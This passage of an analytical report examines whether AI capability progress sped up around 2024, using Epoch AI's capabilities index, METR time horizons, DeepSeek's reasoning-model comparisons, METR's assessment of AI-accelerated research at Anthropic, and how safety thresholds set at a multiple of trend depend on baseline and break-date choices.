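| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
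| Two lines that meet | 43.6 | 47.0 | 49.1 |

After the correction, the kink's lead over the straight line shrinks from 5.2 to 1.5, and its lead over the quadratic almost disappears. An F-test for a change of slope gives about 10, just above the rough 5% threshold of 8.7 for a break date chosen by searching the data. The test also assumes that the records' errors are independent. These 17 records are moderate evidence that progress sped up, but they can't show whether it did so suddenly.

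The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the three oldest models: Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG. They date from the winter of 2021–22 and score 9 to 15 points below GPT-3.5, which came out in March 2022, so they make the early trend much steeper. Without them, and with the break held at the same date, the earlier rate falls from 8.3 to 4.5 points a year and the speed-up grows to 3.6-fold. The kink then also fits clearly better than a quadratic. But estimates for such old models are imprecise, ranging from 94 to 127 for Megatron-Turing NLG. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023.

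Ho and colleagues report a similar effect in the original version of the index, where adding older models reduced the estimated speed-up from 1.95-fold to about 1.7-fold and moved its date from April to mid-2024. The evidence that a speed-up occurred is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader test, which did include smooth curves. It used four measures:

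- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from results on individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME contest and the MathArena collection
- an index built from individual questions in the second version of WeirdML

It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is the measure and t is time.

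| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break if BIC favors it | One change of slope |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A slope that rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A slope that rises as a power of time |
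| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A slope that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a fixed date |

Epoch AI selected models in the four ways described earlier and judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. The first predictions used data up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

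Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. Its main conclusions held for all four ways of selecting models.

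This is stronger evidence of acceleration than the 17-record fit, because a straight line did worse at predicting later models on three measures. The evidence that reasoning models mark the exact turning point is weaker. The other seven curves use only release dates, while the reasoning split also labels each model, and Epoch AI chose that label after reasoning models had proved successful. Epoch AI also notes that the division isn't clean. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

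On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, which isn't the kind of work that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. The index also had too little data from before reasoning models to rule out a speed-up.

The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

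### Did the break come before reasoning models?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, five months after Epoch AI's estimated date for the kink and more than three weeks after the end of the estimate's 90% range. This timing appears to rule out reasoning models as the start of the acceleration.

The early date could, however, come from requiring the two lines to meet. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The lines move apart by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backward, they would meet

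4.7/7.8 ≈ 0.6 years earlier

or in early February 2024. So if a step and a kink both occurred in September, a method that allows only a kink could date the change to the first half of the year.

Even so, models without reasoning training also sped up in 2024. Here are some of their records on the ECI:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
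| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The record rose by 0.3 points in the first year and 11 in the second. A straight line through all nine records from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by 10.8 points a year. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for these models therefore averages a nearly flat year and a fast one.

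The flat year depends on a single estimate, though. Epoch AI puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.2 but the June version at 121.9. If the series began with the June version, the rate before Claude 3 Opus would be 6.4 points a year instead of almost zero. The rate after it would still be 1.7 times as high.

METR's data also show rapid progress before o1-preview. In the figures Epoch AI collected, the longest time horizon rose only from 5.4 to 8.6 minutes between March and November 2023, then stayed there until Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June 2024. That model's October version reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but METR gave all these models the same tasks, so their errors tend to be correlated.

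The date of the METR break is no more certain than that of the ECI break. Epoch AI put it in October 2024. In a separate reanalysis that repeatedly left out a random fifth of METR's record-setting models, half the fitted dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and the earliest 5% fell in January 2023 or before. A two-stage change fits the two measures better than a single break does, with non-reasoning models starting to improve faster in the spring of 2024 and reasoning models adding a jump that September.

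### Benchmarks that changed with the models

The rival explanation is that the index sped up because its benchmarks changed. A smooth, fixed conversion from ability to score can't create a kink, but the conversion behind the ECI isn't fixed, because Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks. Of those that Ho and colleagues list, 17 came out before April 2024 and 22 from that month on. After GPQA Diamond in November 2023, the next to come out was OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, on April 11, 2024, three days after the date of the fitted kink.

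Benchmarks from 2024 onward have about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, and many test mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. Higher discrimination wouldn't affect the index if it were estimated correctly, because the formula divides it out. But the fitting procedure includes regularization, a penalty that pulls the discrimination estimates toward zero. Without the penalty, the new benchmarks' estimated discrimination is about twice that of the old ones.

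Suppose a new benchmark's true slope is 0.16 and an old one's is 0.08, but the penalty lowers the estimate of the new slope to 0.12. A real gain of 10 points then raises the log-odds on the new benchmark by 1.6. Dividing this by the estimated slope of 0.12 gives a gain of 13.3 points on the index. As new benchmarks replace old ones, steady progress therefore appears to speed up by a third.

The mix of skills can have a similar effect. If models improve by 10 points a year in mathematics and coding and by 5 in everything else, raising the share of mathematics and coding in the index from a quarter to three-quarters increases its yearly rise from 6.25 to 8.75 points, a 1.4-fold speed-up. Combined with the effect of the penalty, that would come to about 1.9-fold, enough to explain the whole kink. However, the weights in this example are invented, and nobody has measured how far the real mix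 shifted. A benchmark's release date also isn't a sharp boundary, since testers can run it on older models.

Non-reasoning models' records also accelerated, which counts against this explanation, because that shouldn't have happened if the new benchmarks favored reasoning models in particular. To explain both accelerations, the benchmarks would have to favor something that both kinds of model were getting better at, such as mathematics and coding in general.

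Later revisions of the index also barely changed o3's lead over GPT-4, which was 21.0 points in the data to December 2025 and 20.9 in the September 2026 version. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift the scores of old models. The small change is only weak evidence that the index is stable, because Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models that span most of this range, and old models are rarely tested on new benchmarks.

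Ho and colleagues checked in two ways whether the choice of benchmarks affected their results. First, they randomly dropped some of the benchmarks 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, compared with 0.55 when all benchmarks were included. That supports the average rate but not the break, which they didn't retest. Second, they compared benchmarks that AI companies report results on with benchmarks they don't, using only those from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two months of progress at the later rate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Companies' efforts to do well on well-known benchmarks therefore explain little of the rise.

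The mathematics index is harder to interpret. Of its main components, only MATH Level 5 predates 2024, and its discrimination is 30 to 40% lower than that of the newer ones. Under the rival explanation, the kink should be smaller here than on the ECI, because a smaller change in discrimination would cause a smaller distortion. Its proponent thinks the kink does look smaller, but admits that this may be wishful thinking. A weak kink in mathematics would also count against the reasoning account, because reasoning training should help most in mathematics. However, both indices use the same anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they must rise by the same amount between those two. Any difference in the kink must therefore come largely from earlier models, for which there is little data.

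WeirdML is a useful control because its questions stayed the same, so a change of benchmarks can't have created a kink in its results. Those results show no acceleration, which fits the rival explanation. They fit Epoch AI's view equally well if WeirdML tests skills that reasoning training didn't improve much, or if the sparse early data hid a real speed-up.

In its guide to the ECI, Epoch AI treats the index as a linear scale on which changes in slope mean faster or slower progress. That reading is safe only if new benchmarks measure the same mix of abilities as the old ones. Epoch AI partly acknowledges this when it warns that the acceleration may be limited to fields with easily checked answers. Progress in mathematics and coding could have sped up while general capability accelerated less than the index indicates.

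### Short and long tasks in METR's suite

METR gives every model in a comparison nearly the same tasks, so it avoids the problem of changing benchmarks. But its suite combines very different sets of tasks. A revised version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), describes 66 single-step tasks called SWAA, which take people 1 to 30 seconds; 97 longer tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take 1 minute to 30 hours; and seven research tasks of eight hours each.

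According to the rival explanation, HCAST separates models more sharply than SWAA because its long tasks are chains of steps. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% adds 5 points to its score on a one-step test, but it raises success on a 20-step task from 12% to 36%. Steady progress would then look faster once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. The switch from SWAA to HCAST comes near an average score of 25%, and the plotted trend seems to turn upward around there. If this explanation is right, METR's time horizons and the ECI could share an artifact, because sharper tests of multi-step work were introduced in both just as models got good at it.

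There is some evidence that the task sets differ. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST, and growth from 2023 to 2025 without SWAA was about 20% faster than growth on the full suite since 2019. But a real acceleration in 2024 would also make the later period faster, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from this comparison. Claude Opus 4.6's results provide better evidence. Changing all its failures on short tasks to successes lowered its estimated time horizon by about 25%, which makes sense only if a single logistic curve fits the two sets badly.

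The timing is a serious problem for the rival explanation, however. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 averaged 21% and GPT-4 averaged 36%. The frontier had therefore passed 25% by March 2023, a year before the ECI kink and 19 months before Epoch AI's date for the METR break. GPT-4's time horizon was also well above the one-minute boundary. If the join caused the acceleration, growth should have picked up around then, but the best time horizon barely moved over the next year. The effect could be gradual, because each model's curve depends on both sets of tasks, but that wouldn't explain a pause followed by a sharp rise.

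Another known flaw in the suite works in the opposite direction. The easy range that Nguyen and Fithian found, between about 2 and 30 minutes, makes steady progress look fast while models are in it. The frontier entered this range in early 2023 and left it around October 2024. The suite should therefore have shown a false slowdown at about the time Epoch AI found a speed-up.

METR accepts that the choice of tasks affects the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the trend since 2024. This was mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

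The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%. A 40% acceleration shortens a doubling time by 29%, so a moderate change in the tasks had more than half the effect of the reported break. Task choice could have exaggerated or hidden part of the METR acceleration, but it is much less likely to have created all of it, because growth since 2024 is faster than growth since 2023 on both versions of the suite. The joined task sets are a weak explanation for METR's break, and the claim that both measures share one artifact is much weaker without them. The changing benchmarks may still have enlarged the kink in the ECI.

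### Checks that would decide

The most direct check would be to test models from before and after the break on the same set of questions. Many older commercial models are no longer available, but researchers can still run models with published weights. Examples, with their scores on Epoch AI's index, include Llama 2-70B at 114 (July 2023), Llama 3.1-405B at 129 (July 2024), DeepSeek-V3 at 133 (December 2024), DeepSeek-R1 at 140 (January 2025) and Kimi K2 Thinking at 146 (November 2025).

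On a test with a difficulty of 130 and WeirdML's gentle slope of 0.08, the weakest of these models would score about 21% and the strongest about 78%, so none would be near the floor or ceiling. The test would need to cover a range of subjects, including some that have little to do with coding or mathematics. If the same models showed a kink on the ECI but not on the fixed questions, the changing benchmarks would be the likely cause. A kink in both would be strong evidence of a real acceleration, at least among openly available models.

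Epoch AI could also refit the ECI using only old and new benchmarks with similar discrimination. It could instead score each model only on benchmarks that existed before the model's release, so that nobody could have designed them around its strengths. Both options leave less data, and many older benchmarks are too easy for recent models, so either check might miss a real kink.

Refitting with a different link function would take less work. Ho and colleagues tried one equally good alternative, the cut-off straight line, but didn't report whether the April 2024 break survived. Even the person who proposed the rival explanation expects that it would, so that result would change few minds. If the break disappeared under an equally good link function, that would be strong evidence of an artifact.

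Analysts could rate each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires, then refit the index with the share of such reasoning held constant. If the kink disappeared, that would mean progress had sped up mainly in reasoning. Whether that counts as an acceleration in general capability would depend on how much of the work people want from AI needs such reasoning.

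## Tracing a break to its cause

Even a kink that passes all these checks doesn't show what caused it, because anything that changed at about the same time would fit the same curve. To identify the cause, analysts need evidence from outside the trend.

### Evidence from outside the curve

The simplest such evidence is a date, which can rule out an explanation because a cause has to come before its effect. For example, the first reasoning models can't have started the 2024 acceleration if it was already under way that spring. A matching date is much weaker evidence that an explanation is right. Reasoning training arrived within months of the other changes Epoch AI lists, so the timing fits them all about equally well.

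A controlled comparison can separate the effects of changes that arrived together. A developer trains one copy of a model with the new method and another without it, then gives both the same tests. The difference in scores shows how large a gain the method can produce from that starting point. It doesn't show how much of the industry's progress came from the method, since developers were also improving their base models and data.

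Comparing score gains across subjects also helps identify the cause. If reasoning training caused a speed-up, scores should rise most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and least in recalling facts. An equal rise in all subjects would point to a more general cause, such as better training text. But a developer that gave its models far more practice on mathematics problems would produce much the same pattern as reasoning training.

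Later models show whether a break lasts. If the next few fall back to the old line, the break was probably a measurement error or a one-off gain. If they stay well above it, the break is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is still unknown.

### Reasoning training on a fixed base model

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published scores for its reasoning model R1 and for DeepSeek-V3, which it had released a month earlier. Both were built from the same base model. The log-odds for GPQA Diamond below are corrected for the benchmark's 25% guessing floor.

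| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 41 | 1.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 7 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 30 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 12 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7 | 0.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 5 | 0.3 |

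R1 scored about 7 points higher than V3 on both MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, but it eliminated nearly three-quarters of V3's errors on the first and only an eighth on the second. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from reasoning training. DeepSeek attributed the small gain on software bugs to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because they take so long to grade.

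Some of the differences could come from the benchmarks' different slopes. On Epoch AI's index, R1 is 7 points above V3. If ability had risen by 7 points in every subject, the slopes would have to range from 0.26 for AIME to 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified. That range is much wider than the gap between ARC-AGI's 0.21 and WeirdML's 0.08, so the slopes probably don't explain all of the differences.

V3 isn't a perfect control. DeepSeek had trained it partly on the output of an earlier R1 model, so the table may understate the effect of reasoning training. R1 also received other kinds of fine-tuning. R1-Zero is a cleaner test because DeepSeek gave the base model only reinforcement learning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. Part of that gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

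The earlier comparison between GPT-4o and o1 gives a larger gain on GPQA Diamond, 1.6 in log-odds after the same correction for guessing. But o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and OpenAI may have improved the base model in the meantime.

### Why a step doesn't prove a faster slope

These comparisons are strong evidence that reasoning training caused a step. Whether it also made later progress faster is a separate question. If B is the ability of the best base model and R is what reasoning training adds, the frontier's slope is

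B′ + R′

where the primes stand for change per year. One comparison measures R on one date. If R stayed at 7 points forever, every later reasoning model would be 7 points better than it would otherwise have been, and progress would continue at its old rate. The slope rises only if R keeps growing, or if reasoning models help researchers build better base models.

Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning and other models imply that R does grow, with a gap of about 7.5 points by January 2025. The 7-point gap in DeepSeek's pair fits this well, but given the uncertainty in each score, it fits a constant gap almost as well. A pair from January 2026 would be much more informative, since the trend lines imply a gap of about 15 points by then.

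Such a pair would have to differ in training. Many newer models let users turn lengthy reasoning off, but both settings use the same trained model. Comparing them measures the benefit of a longer answer but not any improvement that training made to short answers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A different cause has been proposed for the speed-up reported since late 2025, namely that AI now does much of the work of improving AI. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team said a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

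The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the choice of scale affects the estimate more than noise in the scores does.

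With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR for this gap. Either the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would lower its baseline. If the recent rate is the same in both analyses, the industry's frontier had previously been rising about 1.36 times as fast as Anthropic's (1.9/1.4). Part of the doubling in Anthropic's rate would then come from catching up with the industry.

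### What the unreleased models add

The results for public models alone are consistent with a single step. The line Anthropic fitted to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released later, scored only 1.0 points above it.

If the rate had doubled in October 2025, an April 2026 model would be about 6.8 points above the line, so Mythos Preview's score fits either a step or a kink (a lasting change in rate). By October 2026, a step would still leave the best model 5.8 points above the line, while a doubled rate would put it 13.6 points above. Anthropic's newest internal models are therefore much better evidence for distinguishing the two than further analysis of Mythos Preview.

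Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the single-step reading valid for the public models but untenable once the internal models are included. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. The increase is small, but more importantly, the later models kept moving further from the old trend line. However, dprkay's reanalysis showed that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller lasting speed-up also fits the data quite well.

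Adding unreleased models creates two new risks. The first is inconsistent dating. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, and the comparison is fair only if every model is dated the same way. If an analyst dated older models by public release and new ones by internal access, a two-month lag between the two would make the latest 14 months of progress appear to take 12, a false speed-up of 17%. The second is selection bias. A company has many unfinished and experimental models, and including the best of them only for the recent period would raise the recent slope.

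Outsiders can check the result against Epoch AI's index, which uses public models. Epoch's September 2026 trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, no faster than the 15.5 it had found for the frontier from April 2024 to December 2025. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the older one includes the step to reasoning models, but neither is evidence of a recent doubling.

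Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November. Extending the September line to that month gives about 167.5, so the model was five or six months ahead of the trend. If the frontier was on the line in October 2025, it has since risen about 1.4 times as fast as before, the same ratio that METR found for all developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that Fable's score "is just one data point".

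### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if Anthropic is progressing at 2.0 times its old rate, it would progress at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain.

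METR thinks much of the initial speed-up came from something other than AI, so the date of the break is poor evidence that AI caused it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some recent progress sped up because reinforcement learning had made improvements easier to find, without any increase in research effort. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the trend would predict, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. METR's finding makes above-trend compute unlikely to explain the whole year, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic put an unusually large share of its compute into one model.

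Anthropic has also changed its explanation. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method, Anthropic attributed the upward bend at Mythos Preview to advances by human researchers.

One way to test whether AI is the cause is to ask whether its effect on researchers is large enough. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the rate of progress to double. The factor is more than two because progress comes from both compute and better methods, and compute growth hasn't sped up. With the values used earlier in this report, compute adds 0.27 units a year and methods add 0.30. To double the total of 0.57, methods would have to add 0.87, or 2.9 times as much, which is within Cotra's range.

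Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of finding better methods rises with the square root of labor:

required labor speed-up = 2.9² ≈ 8

Cotra gives a range of about 4 to 9 and raises it to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

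The agreement is striking, but it is weak evidence. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, as very loose evidence. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to labor. If labor counted for one-third instead of one-half, researchers would need to be about 24 times faster, and if it counted for two-thirds, about 5 times. Output figures aren't much stronger evidence. *Anthropic's When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

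A direct test would give some researchers AI tools and withhold them from others. METR has tried this with open-source software developers. One trial, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from the tools are probably the least willing to give them up, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Time was also hard to measure for people running several AI agents at once.

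Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only the speed of individual tasks. To learn whether AI doubles the rate at which models improve, Anthropic would have to run two comparable research programs, one with AI and one without, for long enough to produce new models.

### What the redactions leave out

METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvement in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also gives no public figures for individual stages of training, so outsiders can't check whether progress sped up most in the stages where AI does most of the work.

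Outsiders can see the AECI results behind the estimate of a doubled rate, but the redactions largely hide the reasons for attributing most of the increase to AI. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its confidence deserves some weight because it saw far more than anyone else outside the company, but readers can't tell whether a different team would have drawn the same conclusion from the same data.

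The evidence is also strongest for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much.

### Safety thresholds set at a multiple of trend

This dispute matters because of Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version measures the doubling against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

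Such a threshold doesn't require naming a dangerous score on a particular test. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a similar approach for all the main developers: measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and decide whether a new model breaks it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they estimate expected harm instead. They treat automated research differently because it has no single route to harm and could make many other risks worse.

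It also matters what is being doubled. Anthropic changed its wording after readers pointed out that an earlier version could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In the simple model above, doubling productivity would make methods improve 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A company could therefore meet the productivity threshold long before the progress threshold.

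The next table shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. The first four rows come from METR's assessment and the discussion of it, and the last three from Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview.

| Choice | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including newer internal ones | 1.9 |
| Earlier estimate, without those internal models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
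| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Break at Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 |
| Break at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |

With a threshold of 2, someone who chose the break date after seeing the data could report that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, just reached it or passed it easily. The 4.28 comes from a very short recent period, since Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by about two months. To prevent such choices from deciding the outcome, a company would need to fix the index, the baseline period, the set of models and the method of choosing a break before seeing the results. It would also need a rule for replacing saturated benchmarks.

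A point estimate isn't enough either, so the policy has to specify how likely a doubling of research speed must be before it triggers action. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in these estimates.

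On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Including expectations lets a company act before the trend confirms a change, which is valuable if progress has doubled in speed, because a year's delay then allows two years of progress at the old rate. It also makes the decision harder to audit, because outsiders can't check a forecast against scores that don't exist yet.

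### When the baseline moves

A threshold set at a multiple of the trend can fail completely if the company keeps updating the trend. Suppose an index rises 10 points in the first year and each year's gain is 30% larger than the last.

| Year | Gain in the year | Relative to year 1 | Relative to the average of the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | |
| 2 | 13.0 | 1.3 | |
| 3 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
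| 4 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Progress is more than double a fixed baseline by year 4, but its ratio to the previous two years stays at 1.5 however fast progress becomes. Steady growth in the yearly gain would trigger a doubling threshold with this moving baseline only if each gain were at least 62% larger than the last.

Anthropic's wording guards against this by referring to a period before AI contributed much to research, but that period still needs dates. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until early 2024, by 15 until October 2025 and by 28 since then. The recent rate is 3.5 times the first rate and 1.9 times the second. The "fastest sustained rate" is 15 if AI wasn't already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025. If it was, the proper baseline is 8 and progress easily passed the threshold.

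An old baseline has a different weakness. Comparisons with it also count accelerations unrelated to AI doing research. For example, reasoning training could double the rate relative to 2023 even if people had done all the work. Anthropic's other condition, a plausible link to automation, is meant to exclude such cases, so a company can't tell from the trend alone whether it has met the threshold.
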